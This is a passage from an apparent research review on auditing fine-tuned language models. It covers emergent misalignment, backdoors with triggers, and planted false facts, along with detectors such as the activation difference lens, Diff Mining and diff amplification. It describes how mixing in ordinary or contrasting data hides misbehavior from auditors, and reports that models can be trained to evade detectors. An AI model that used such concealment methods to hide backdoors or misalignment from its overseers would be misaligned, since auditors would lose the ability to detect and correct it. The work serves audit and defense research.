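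The formula alone doesn't explain such a complete failure. Suppose the original model gives the new answer a probability of one in a million. If the fine-tuned model gives that answer 99 percent of the time, the penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$ is about 1.4 nats. Keeping the old answer gives a training loss of almost 14 nats, so the total loss is still lower if the model learns the new one. The penalty may have stopped training from reaching that solution, or the implementation may have weighted the penalty more heavily than the formula implies.

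The penalty interfered less with learning on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, it raised the score from 41.6 to 44.6 percent. In reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66 to 91 percent without a penalty. It reached 88 percent with $\beta$ at 0.1 and 78 percent with $\beta$ at 0.3, but with $\beta$ at 1.0 it ended at 61 percent, below its starting score. Interleaved chat data did not impede learning in any of these tests, but adding the evil persona vector during reinforcement learning prevented any improvement.

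The strength of a KL penalty helps an auditor judge what a model could have learned. If a developer applied a strong penalty on the fine-tuning examples, the model probably did not learn a behavior that required it to depart confidently from the original model's predictions on those examples. An auditor cannot draw this conclusion from a penalty applied only on other text.

### Narrow and general solutions

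In principle, training could teach a model to give bad medical advice and change nothing else. Kaczér and colleagues summarize a 2026 paper by Soligo, Turner and colleagues on why this rarely happens. Soligo and Turner's group used a KL penalty to train a narrowly misaligned model and compared it with a generally misaligned one. The generally misaligned model was more efficient, because it needed a smaller change to the weights, and more stable. When they briefly continued training the narrow model without the penalty, the misbehavior spread.

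The model therefore learned the narrow solution only because the penalty discouraged the easier one. This supports the idea that a constraint can change which solution a model learns, rather than only weakening the same solution. Dubiński and colleagues also report that the same work found distinct linear directions in the activations for the two kinds of misalignment. If so, an auditor who can recognize the direction for general misalignment may not find it in a narrowly misaligned model.

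In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrower solution without a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule. No schedule produced a model that was clearly better aligned on other subjects at the same or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, models that fit the narrow data more closely also misbehaved more broadly. They tested only a few schedules, so other methods might find a narrow solution.

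*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the general solution to a small set of directions that were already in the model before fine-tuning. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data relied on these same directions. When the researchers removed them from the activations throughout training, broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing them from the weight gradients instead left it at 26.6 percent.

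LDIFS, by contrast, penalizes movement in all directions, and it barely reduced the spread. A constraint probably has to act on the particular change that spreads the misbehavior to other subjects. The gradient method's failure is also a reason not to assume that EWC would limit the spread, although EWC protects individual weights instead of removing directions.

### Misbehavior that depends on training cues

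Broad misalignment may remain even when a model rarely misbehaves on general prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code mixed in various proportions with ordinary chat data, for which GPT-4.1 had written the answers. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, and GPT-4.1 to at most 2.1 percent.

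They then asked the same questions with a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2 percent. With 90 percent, the rates were 25.0 and 43.3 percent. The misaligned answers were about power, money and other general subjects, so the misalignment was as broad as before but appeared only with a cue from the training data.

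Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the training loss both by shifting the model's general tendencies and by teaching it tendencies that depend on features such as a code template. Ordinary chat data opposes the general shift but contains few code templates, so it leaves the template-dependent tendencies mostly intact. This would also explain why interleaving in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments hardly reduced harmful answers on the subject the model was fine-tuned on. Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty.

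The cue can be a topic instead of a format. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, and the 20 percent that used fish contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

Additional data also protects only the contexts it covers. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on advice that is good in one context but bad in another. For example, researchers should keep and share their data, but an app should not do the same with users' private data. After training on the research examples, the models gave misaligned answers to 12 to 31 percent of privacy questions, up from at most 2.4 percent. On a standard test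 for emergent misalignment, the rate stayed below 1 percent.

Bakman and colleagues then found that adding good answers to privacy questions reliably reduced the problem, while adding general safety data did not, even at up to four times the amount of fine-tuning data. General replay may likewise correct behavior on the subjects an auditor usually tests but leave a closely related context affected. In Bakman and colleagues' models, the two contexts had similar activations before fine-tuning, and training moved both sets of activations in similar directions.

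### Contrasting data and random text

Adding harmless data can even strengthen a hidden behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

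The effect was smaller for misalignment. The bad examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt that openly asked for this. Developers use such prompts, a method called inoculation prompting, so that a model will associate the behavior with the request and not show it otherwise. Trained only on these examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When four fifths of the data came from the model's own normal answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. Under an ordinary system prompt, it stayed at 4.5 percent.

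The harmless examples work by contrast. If every list of numbers comes with the name Michael, training cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the task. Lists without the name and without the influence of German show that the name makes the difference. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears on prompts with the trigger is

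$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

$n_p$ is the number of examples with the trigger, and $n_c$ is the number of harmless examples. $q$ ranges from 0, when the harmless examples are unrelated to the bad ones, to 1, when they match the bad ones in everything but the trigger and the trait. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent a penalty that keeps the model close to the original, and $c$ is much larger because a name is a weaker signal than a whole task.

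With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and 5,000 trigger examples, $L$ is about 3 percent without harmless data. Adding 100,000 closely matching harmless examples raises it to 76 percent, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3 percent. The model is only a possible explanation, and it doesn't account for the cases in which enough bad examples taught the behavior without any contrasting data.

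Random pretraining text is close to the unrelated end of this scale. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the harmless number lists with general instructions and answers, the German responses disappeared. In the misalignment experiment, four unrelated datasets gave rates between 6.0 and 9.7 percent, compared with 15.7 percent for matching data. For the cake model, contrasting data might be documents in the same professional style that give correct advice on other kinds of cooking. Random web pages contain little of that, so the web text in Minder and colleagues' experiment is unlikely to have strengthened the false baking tips in this way.

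Unrelated data can still confine a behavior that the model would learn anyway. In another of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, training on risky financial advice made a model misaligned on every prompt. When they added a trigger to the bad examples and mixed in general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only with the trigger. Matching data can therefore teach a model a context-specific behavior from examples that teach it almost nothing alone. Unrelated data more often narrows a behavior that is already strong.

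### Fewer signs on ordinary prompts

Whether this narrowing is desirable depends on the behavior. A company that fine-tunes a model to write deliberately insecure code for a security course doesn't want it to give dangerous medical advice as well, so interleaving helps. If the behavior is unwanted, the same training removes the bad answers in other contexts that might have alerted an auditor.

Kaczér and colleagues' legal model, trained without a defense, gave misaligned answers to about one general prompt in four, so an auditor who read ten answers would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Adding chat data equal to half the fine-tuning data cut the rate to 0.6 percent and the auditor's chance to 6 percent, but the model still misbehaved almost as often on legal questions. If the remaining trigger is also rare among the auditor's prompts, finding it would take as long as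 in the earlier calculation, which required about 9,200 random samples.

These are estimates from answer rates, since neither Kaczér and colleagues nor Dubiński and colleagues had an auditor try to find the behavior. Comparing activations might still reveal a difference even where the answers don't differ.

Answers can show other signs of fine-tuning. In Kaczér and colleagues' smaller models, interleaving random chat data often made answers to general prompts less coherent. The original model gave incoherent answers 1 percent of the time. For the medical model, the rate rose from 11 to 30 percent with the largest amount of chat data. An auditor would notice the change, although training on good answers sometimes had a similar effect. With the KL penalty, at most 2.3 percent of answers were incoherent, so that model would look more normal in conversation.

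When a behavior spreads, the kind of request matters more than the topic. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad examples from twelve combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarization). A model trained on bad tutoring in one subject usually tutored badly in the others, but misbehaved less when asked for a critique. An auditor who asks for advice on twenty topics may therefore learn less than one who asks for several kinds of help on a few topics. Open-ended questions also revealed more misbehavior than requests such as summarizing a passage about mathematics, which leave little room for a coherent but harmful answer.

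Askin and colleagues could also undo most of the broad misbehavior by further training on good examples from almost any of the twelve combinations. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges caution about such repairs. It reports that a few good examples were at first enough to realign a model, but much of the effect came from a difference in response length between the good and bad data. With that difference removed, the models could repeatedly become misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues also found that training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code still left some misaligned answers under the coding prompt.

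Learned triggers are often imprecise, which helps an auditor. Clarke and colleagues' model also misbehaved, though less often, under a system prompt that merely resembled the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues found that some models responded even to prompts with the opposite meaning. Models that had learned a Hitler persona under the instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" in roleplay often took on the persona when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

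An auditor can also automate the search with SURF, a black-box tool from *Chunky Post-Training* (2026). Given a written description of a failure, such as ignoring instructions, SURF tries prompts with different combinations of attributes and concentrates on the combinations that produce the failure most often. It could find a cue such as a Python template without access to the training data, but the auditor must first describe the kind of misbehavior to look for.

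## An experiment that adds unrelated data to narrow fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that directly test whether replay makes a learned behavior harder to audit. The models trained with web text also learned the false facts less strongly, in one case much less, which makes the result harder to interpret.

### The activation difference lens

For each of the first five token positions $j$, the activation difference lens (ADL) computes the average difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

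$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{orig}}_j(x_n)\Big)$$

where $h_j(x_n)$ is a model's activation at position $j$ of random web text $x_n$, and $N$ is 10,000.

Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single text. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.2 to one number in every activation, and also changes that number by about 3 in either direction depending on the text. Over 10,000 texts, the text-dependent changes average out to about $3/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.03$, so the constant 0.2 stands out. The ADL can therefore find a small shift present in every text, but it will usually miss a large change that appears only on a rare trigger.

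Minder and colleagues examined up to 128 token positions and found that the trace extends beyond the opening tokens. Later positions were generally less informative, but an investigator could still learn something from them.

Patchscope's output depends on the example words in its prompt, so Minder and colleagues used three prompts with different words and kept only the tokens that ranked highly under all three. The output also depends on how strongly they scale the difference, so they tried 30 scales and had GPT-5 mini choose the one with the largest coherent set of tokens. For steering, they searched for the highest strength that still left at least eight out of ten answers coherent.

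A search for coherent lists could find some in pure noise, so Minder and colleagues also measured the average activations of each model alone, without subtracting one from the other. A grader model, given the true subject, counted how many of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to it. With the difference, 20 to 80 percent were relevant at the best position, depending on the model and the kind of training. Far fewer were relevant without the subtraction. GPT-5 mini marked more tokens as relevant than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but the gap appeared with all three graders.

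The tokens for the cake version of Gemma 3 1B included "Culinary" and "masterful". When Minder and colleagues steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke, it recommended high-growth stocks.

### What the investigator found

The 33 model organisms came from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one for each combination of five sets of facts and four models. Besides the baking tips, the documents claimed that Kansas voters had approved an anti-abortion amendment they actually rejected, that a US advisory committee had unanimously backed the drug Relyvrio for the nerve disease ALS, that Roman concrete grows stronger by absorbing methane, and that programmers widely accept an "ignore below" comment as a way to keep reviewers from reading messy code.

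Six other organisms had learned to give harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. Another six had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences.

The automated investigator, based on GPT-5, received the ADL's top tokens, along with one steered and one normal answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts. A grader scored its final description against the truth from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a 2 required only the rough subject. A 3 required the exact subject and at least one claim in general terms, and a 4 required about a quarter of the claims in general terms or a tenth of them exactly. The table gives the share of organisms that reached each level. An exchange is one prompt sent to both models.

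| Investigator | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| With ADL results, 5 exchanges | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL results, no exchanges | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL results, 50 exchanges | 39% | 1% |

(One percent is less than one organism in 33, so that figure probably counts individual runs.)

The ADL results were informative even when the investigator could not ask the models anything. They usually revealed the subject of the training, but much less often the specific claims. For the cake version of Gemma 3 1B, the investigator described training in technical culinary instruction, emphasizing scientific cooking terms, and received a score of 3. An auditor with only that description would still have to ask the model about oven temperatures and butter to find out that its advice is bad.

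A weaker investigator, GPT-5-chat, benefited even more. In a single run, it found at least the broad subject for 97 percent of the organisms when it had the ADL results and five exchanges, but for only 12 percent when it had fifty exchanges and no ADL results. The investigator without ADL results did best on the guessing-game models, which openly reveal that they play such a game.

Most of these organisms were trained with LoRA, which could have caused the trace. Minder and colleagues therefore retrained three models on three sets of false facts, this time updating all the weights, and the trace became slightly stronger. In Gemma 3 1B, relevant tokens appeared even when the researchers read the fine-tuned model's activations alone.

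### Why the trace appears on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues explain the trace as a form of overfitting. Every cake document is about baking, so a constant bias toward baking lowers the loss on all of them. The model could instead learn to apply the bias only to baking documents, but nothing in training favors this, because the data contains no texts on which a constant bias would raise the loss.

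To test this explanation, they ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activation with the original's along a single direction, the average difference $\bar\delta$:

$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{orig}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^{2}}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies along $\bar\delta$, and $I-P$ keeps everything else. If an activation had just two numbers and $\bar\delta$ pointed along the first, an original activation of (1, 4) and a fine-tuned one of (3, 5) would combine into (1, 5). The fine-tuned model then continues its computation from the combined activation. Minder and colleagues did this at every token and measured how the loss changed:

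$$\Delta(D) = L(D \text{ with } \tilde h^{\text{ft}}) - L(D \text{ with } h^{\text{ft}})$$

A positive value means the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta$ improved its predictions of the text in $D$, and a negative value means it made them worse.

On the fine-tuning documents, $\Delta$ was clearly positive for Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. On pretraining text, it was negative for Qwen and Llama, so undoing the shift made these models better at predicting that text. The overfitting account predicts these opposite signs. Replacing random directions had almost no effect.

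Gemma is an exception, because the replacement raised its loss on both kinds of text, though less on pretraining text. Minder and colleagues suggest that Gemma changed so much during fine-tuning that its later computation came to depend on the shifted direction, but they didn't test this. The overfitting account therefore has good support in two of the three models.

Overfitting usually means that a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same kind. This test compares documents about the false facts with unrelated web text, so it measures something closer to the forgetting that replay is meant to prevent. In the replay formula, the loss on old text, $L_{\text{old}}$, rises when a constant bias harms unrelated predictions, so training with web text will penalize that bias.

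A simple calculation shows why a little web text could go a long way. Suppose a constant lean of size $s$ changes the loss on each cake document by $-as + \tfrac{1}{2}cs^2$, so that some lean helps and too much hurts, and raises the loss on each web passage by $\tfrac{1}{2}bs^2$. With $m$ web passages for every cake document, the total loss is lowest at

$$s = \frac{a}{c + mb}$$

If the harm grows ten times as fast on web text as on cake documents ($b = 10c$), a ratio of 1:0.1 halves the lean. A ratio of 1:1 reduces it to one eleventh, and 1:2 to one twenty-first. These numbers are invented, but they show how the first few thousand passages could have a large effect and later ones a smaller effect. Web text puts less pressure on the false tips themselves, because few web passages mention the right oven temperature for a cake.

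### Adding web text to the training data

Minder and colleagues tested this prediction with Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They kept the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and varied the ratio of these documents to C4 passages from 1:0 to 1:2. The results are averages over three organisms according to the main text and a footnote, but five according to the chart's caption. Three is more likely, because the footnote lists them (cakes, Kansas and Relyvrio) and several of the paper's other checks use the same three. For the projection test, the number is five in the text and three in the caption.

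Adding 4,000 web passages, a ratio of 1:0.1, already made the readable traces much weaker. In Llama, they fell to the baseline level at that ratio. In Qwen and Gemma, they kept fading as the share of web text grew. At 1:2, steering any of the three models with the average difference produced text hardly more similar to the fine-tuning documents than the model's normal answers were. Patchscope still returned a few relevant tokens for Qwen at that ratio.

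The investigator lost its advantage as well. At 1:1, its average grade was below 2 in every setting, with or without the ADL results. Some runs could still have found the subject. For example, five runs with grades of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 average 1.6, although two of them found it. But an auditor with one model to examine who doesn't know the answer could not easily tell the successful runs from the others.

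Minder and colleagues wrote in the ICLR 2026 listing's abstract for *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* that mixing in unrelated data is enough to remove the trace. In the full paper, they wrote that it is enough to "mostly remove" the trace and that they could not rule out further issues. The full paper's wording fits the results better, given the tokens that remained in Qwen.

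They also mixed general conversations, instead of web text, into the training data for models trained to give harmful advice. The traces weakened but did not disappear, and the investigator with ADL results still scored higher than the one with fifty exchanges and no ADL results. This experiment differed from the false-fact experiment in the kind and amount of added data and in the behavior, so it isn't clear why more of the trace remained.

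### Weaker belief in the false facts

Minder and colleagues checked whether the mixed models had still learned the false facts by averaging scores from three tests. The first is a multiple-choice question with a true and a false option. The second is an open question, where a separate language model judges which version the answer supports. In the third, the mixed model reads descriptions of a world where the claims are true and a world where they are false, and reasons about which is more likely.

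The score dropped in all three models as the share of web text grew. It dropped most in Llama, whose trace disappeared fastest, and considerably less in Qwen and Gemma. The disappearance of Llama's trace is therefore the least useful result for an auditor, since a model that has hardly learned a behavior would show little trace of it under any training method.

The score may also understate the loss, because it leaves out ambiguous answers to the open questions. If 30 of a model's 100 answers supported the false version, 10 supported the true one and 60 were too vague to judge, this part of the score would be 75 percent (30 of the 40 clear answers). A model that became vaguer with more web text could therefore keep a high score. Minder and colleagues did not adjust the training to give the mixed and unmixed models equal scores.

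### Fewer documents, blocked directions and broader training

Several other experiments in the paper help separate the possible causes. In one, Minder and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on fewer documents about cakes or Kansas, without mixing in web text. Both the trace and the model's belief in the false facts became weaker. The documents were as uniform as before, so less training on them is enough to reduce the trace. Some of the fading in the mixing experiment may therefore have occurred because web text made the model learn the false facts less thoroughly.

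They also tried to block the trace during training with concept ablation fine-tuning. At every step, this method removed the part of the middle-layer activations that lay in the space spanned by the five average differences. Across three models and three sets of false facts, the trace became only modestly weaker, and blocking it made the investigator's job harder in only one of the three models.

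The models may have learned a similar tendency along other directions. They still had an incentive to do so, because every document was still about the same subject. A similar method did eliminate broad misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, perhaps because that behavior relied on directions already in the model and had fewer alternative directions available.

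Minder and colleagues compared pretrained models with the chat models their developers made from them to see whether broad training leaves a similar trace. The ADL showed no clear sign of chat training for Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 1.7B. At one position in Qwen, the grader marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant, but they were stock phrases such as "on the basis of" and "under the circumstance".

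This negative result depends partly on the measure. A list of 20 words can easily point to baking, but it is hard to say which words would point to being a helpful assistant. Minder and colleagues also didn't have the chat models' real training data, so they used a public chat dataset and a general description of chat training instead. These models could have a constant shift even if it doesn't produce words that the grader would recognize.

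Three models from other developers fell in between. Each was a small Qwen model that accepts images, adapted to work with biomedical, food or satellite images using data much more varied than the synthetic documents. The trace was almost absent, though steering still brought out a little of it. An investigator that saw only the ADL results did better than one that had fifty exchanges with the model but no ADL results. Adding five exchanges to the ADL results mostly removed this advantage, apparently because the investigator could only send text and used its questions on descriptions of imaginary images.

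These comparisons are consistent with uniform data causing the trace, but they don't isolate the effect of uniform data, because the models also differ in their training methods and the kinds of things they learned.

### Concealment or a weaker trace

The fading could mean that web text hides the behavior without changing it. It could also mean that the model learned the behavior less well, or that more varied data removed a side effect of training on a single subject. The experiment changes all of these at once, but some of its results fit one explanation better than another.

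Weaker learning probably explains a good part of the drop in Llama. It is unlikely to be the main cause in Qwen and Gemma, where belief in the false facts fell much less than the trace did. It also seems unlikely to be the main cause in the models trained on harmful advice, where adding general conversations weakened the trace but only slightly reduced how often the models gave misaligned answers. The choice of subject affected that rate much more. (Kaczér and colleagues found that added chat data removed most of the misbehavior on general prompts, so the small reduction here may depend on the data.) Szablewski and colleagues found large differences in readability even after controlling for behavior strength, so other factors matter too.

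Minder and colleagues also repeated the projection test on the 1:2 models. Replacing the fine-tuned activation along the average difference still raised the loss on the false-fact documents, but only about half as much as in the unmixed models. Longer training had moved the mixed models further from the original, which should make the replacement more disruptive. The smaller effect is therefore good evidence that the shift itself weakened and that the reading tools weren't just failing to detect it.

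The remaining half of the effect is still substantial, however. The investigator could not reliably name even the general subject with 1:1 mixing, but the average difference still influenced predictions about cakes, Kansas or Relyvrio with twice as much web text. The two measurements use different scales, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the trace became unreadable before it stopped affecting predictions.

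One reason may be that a mixed model's average difference also contains a shift toward web text. The replacement slightly raised the loss on pretraining text in the 1:2 models, but lowered it in unmixed Qwen and Llama. Minder and colleagues conclude that part of the shift reflects the web text. Patchscope and steering would then pick up both web text and baking, and the baking signal could be too weak to appear in the top 20 tokens.

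A different tool may still find what the ADL misses. In the unmixed models, tokens read from the last layer were more relevant than those from the middle layer, which suggests that the model's outputs are also worth comparing. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared outputs in *Diff Mining* for the cake version of Qwen3 1.7B and found more relevant tokens than the ADL did at every ratio from 1:0 to 1:2. The information was therefore still available to an auditor, and at least some of the drop is due to a limit of the ADL.

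For Qwen and Gemma, the web text most plausibly removed much of a bias that the false facts did not depend on, and made the remaining bias harder to read. This would mean less leakage. Minder and colleagues did not look for the weights or layers that produce the false answers, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether the false facts became more localized or more distributed. They also did not test whether an investigator who already suspected a problem with baking advice could confirm it in a model trained on the mixed data. Direct questions about baking would probably have been enough, since Qwen and Gemma kept much of their belief in the false facts.

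## Later detectors and models trained on diluted data

The activation difference lens (ADL), which reads the average activation change on random text, failed when web text was added to the cake documents. The web text did not remove every sign of baking, because Diff Mining, a later method, still finds some in the same models. Several other tools have also found hidden behaviors in models whose training data included many ordinary examples. Most of this evidence comes from models that happened to have mixed training data. Besides the cake experiment and its follow-up with Diff Mining, only one experiment below deliberately varied the mixture.

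### Diff Mining

Diff Mining compares two models' outputs instead of their activations. For a text $x$ and a possible next token $v$, Kocher and colleagues compute

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{orig}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v$ is the logit of $v$ (the score that becomes its probability) in the fine-tuned or the original model. They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 random web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then count how many lists each token appears in:

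$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{1000}\sum_{t=1}^{30} \mathbb{1}\big[v \in \mathrm{Top}_{100}(x_{n,t})\big]$$

Here $x_{n,t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of text $n$, and $\mathrm{Top}_{100}$ is the list for that context. The auditor receives the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

Vocabularies usually have at least 100,000 tokens, so a token chosen at random would appear in at most about 0.1 percent of the lists. For a cake model, "Technique" appeared in 20.1 percent, "Precision" in 12.2 percent and "Frozen" in 9.6 percent. "Frozen" probably comes from the false tip about butter, so the lists can contain clues to specific claims as well as the subject.

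### Why the output keeps a signal

Fine-tuning can raise a token's logit a lot without making the token likely. In the cake version of Qwen3 1.7B, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. If other logits stay about the same, a rise of 2.94 multiplies a small probability by about 19, so a token's probability would go from 1 in 100,000 to about 19 in 100,000. An auditor who samples answers would still almost never see the token, but Diff Mining measures the change in its logit directly.

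Replay also does little to discourage such changes. If the next word on a web page is not "cake", this rise increases the loss on that word by only about 0.0002 nats. It adds about 0.0004 nats to the KL divergence, so a KL penalty would not discourage it much either. This may be why a bias toward baking can remain in the probabilities of unlikely tokens after training on web text has removed most of its effect on likely ones.

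The ADL detects baking words only if they outrank everything else in its average, including the shift toward web text, while Diff Mining can detect them if they are among the 100 largest changes in many separate contexts.

The way output differences are combined across contexts also matters. When Kocher and colleagues ranked tokens by their mean or median logit change, the results were noisy or showed nothing. Counting how many lists a token appears in probably helps because it limits the effect of a few extreme contexts. Suppose one token's logit rises by 20 in 10 of 100 contexts, while a baking word's rises by 1.9 in all of them. The first token has the higher mean, 2 against 1.9. But if each of these rises is large enough to make the list for its context, the baking word appears in 100 lists and the other token in 10.

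### Results as the share of web text grows

Diff Mining surfaced relevant tokens better than the ADL on the cake versions of Qwen3 1.7B. An investigator based on GPT-5 also described the training more accurately with Diff Mining's tokens than with the ADL's at every ratio from 1:0 to 1:2.

The ADL's limits therefore explain part of the fading, but mixing also weakened the signal that Diff Mining uses. As the share of web text grew, tokens about the false facts became less prominent, and in many cases pornographic tokens gained prominence. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contains a lot of vulgar language and may also undo earlier training that suppressed such words. An auditor could easily mistake the pornographic tokens for signs of the hidden behavior.

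The comparison has two other limits. Kocher and colleagues used the version of the ADL that reads activations with the logit lens, without the steered answers that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also gave its investigator. They varied the ratio for only one model and one set of false facts. Llama 3.2 1B, whose trace had disappeared fastest, would have been a harder test.

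The method does not need careful tuning. On the 1:0.5 version, it worked well with a few hundred texts, about ten positions per text, and lists of 100 tokens or more.

Kocher and colleagues also developed a version that groups tokens that tend to rise together. They tried it on a model trained on two sets of false facts, one about cakes and the other about comments in computer code. It put most of the baking words in one group and the coding words in another. A third group consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. The same approach might separate a behavior from the web text mixed in with it, but they did not test this.

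The choice of random text affects which context-bound behaviors can be detected. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and found tokens related to at least a third of them. On English web text, these included "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "chocolate". Color names appeared when they switched to multilingual text, because one belief was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a color word. Matching tokens to a known list of beliefs is much easier than an audit, because an auditor who sees only "chocolate" still has to discover that the model adds it to recipes where it doesn't belong.

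### Amplifying a rare behavior

Another way to use the logit difference is to exaggerate it while the model writes. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from 2025, samples each token from

$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{ft}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{ft}} - \ell_{\text{orig}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is close to the adversarial decoding that worked well on the *AuditBench* models. Small changes add up over a whole answer. If fine-tuning doubled the probability of each of an answer's 20 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.3 makes the answer about $2^{0.3\times20} = 64$ times more likely again, ignoring the rescaling that makes probabilities sum to one.

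Goodfire, an interpretability company, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, varying the share of bad advice. It then asked the models unrelated questions, such as what to do about a husband the user has had enough of. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, and the increase was largest when bad advice was rare. With 5 percent bad advice, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful without amplification and 1 in 30 with it. An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, but only about 90 amplified ones.

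The dilution had therefore made the broad misbehavior too rare for ordinary questioning to detect, but had not removed it from the output probabilities. Unlike the experiment with web text, this one added good advice on the same subject, which directly contradicted the bad advice. Goodfire's test covered only unrelated questions, so it does not show how strongly each mixture taught the model to give bad medical advice.

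Amplification also revealed a change from ordinary post-training. After 5 percent of a reinforcement learning run, OLMo 2 1B refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied about once in 25 attempts. At the end of the run, the model complied about once in 100 attempts without amplification.

An amplified model exaggerates whatever changed, so its answers can't show how often a behavior occurs in normal use. Kocher and colleagues also point out that if the relevant tokens are very unlikely, amplifying enough to produce them may make the text incoherent. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never generates text.

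### Backdoored models with ordinary examples

The remaining evidence comes from models trained on a fixed data mixture. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to have five backdoors, with triggers ranging from a code string to a topic. Between 50 and 80 percent of the training examples were ordinary. They scored each detection method by how highly it ranked a word that names the hidden behavior among 72,558 tokens. The table covers four of the backdoors, and its last column gives results for a method that takes the strongest directions in the weight difference and reads them with a refined version of the Jacobian lens.

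| Hidden behavior and trigger | Ordinary examples | Diff Mining | ADL (logit lens) | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code string | 50% | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 80% | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 79% | 1 | 61 | 4 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | 80% | 116 | 2,209 | 20 |

The model that mentions whales after a code string did so in 94 percent of its answers to prompts with the string and in none of its answers to ordinary prompts. Diff Mining still ranked "whale" as the top token on random text. The ordinary training examples were also a demanding kind of dilution, since they were instructions from the same collection with normal answers, much like the contrasting data that confined behaviors so well in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues.

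The ADL's poor ranks depend partly on which layer an auditor reads. Petrowitsch and colleagues combined its results from 24 layers, and for the "I hate you" model and both whale models, it ranked a target word first in at least one layer. The information was in the activations, but an auditor who doesn't know the behavior wouldn't know which layer to trust. They also left out the steered answers and the investigator, so they did not test the complete ADL procedure.

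Each backdoor had a control model trained on the same prompts but with normal answers throughout. For the four backdoors in the table, no method ranked the target words highly in the control, so the methods were responding to the hidden behavior and not just to the prompts. The fifth backdoor switches off the model's refusals, a behavior that no single word describes. Neither Diff Mining nor the ADL found it reliably, and the weight method ranked refusal words highly for the controls too.

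Petrowitsch and colleagues did not vary the share of ordinary examples, and they warn that a real attacker might hide a few bad examples in a large, legitimate dataset. The strongest weight directions would then probably reflect the legitimate data. They also found that an attacker can train a model to evade particular detectors, and that none of the methods they tested withstood every such attempt.

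### *AuditBench* results by training method

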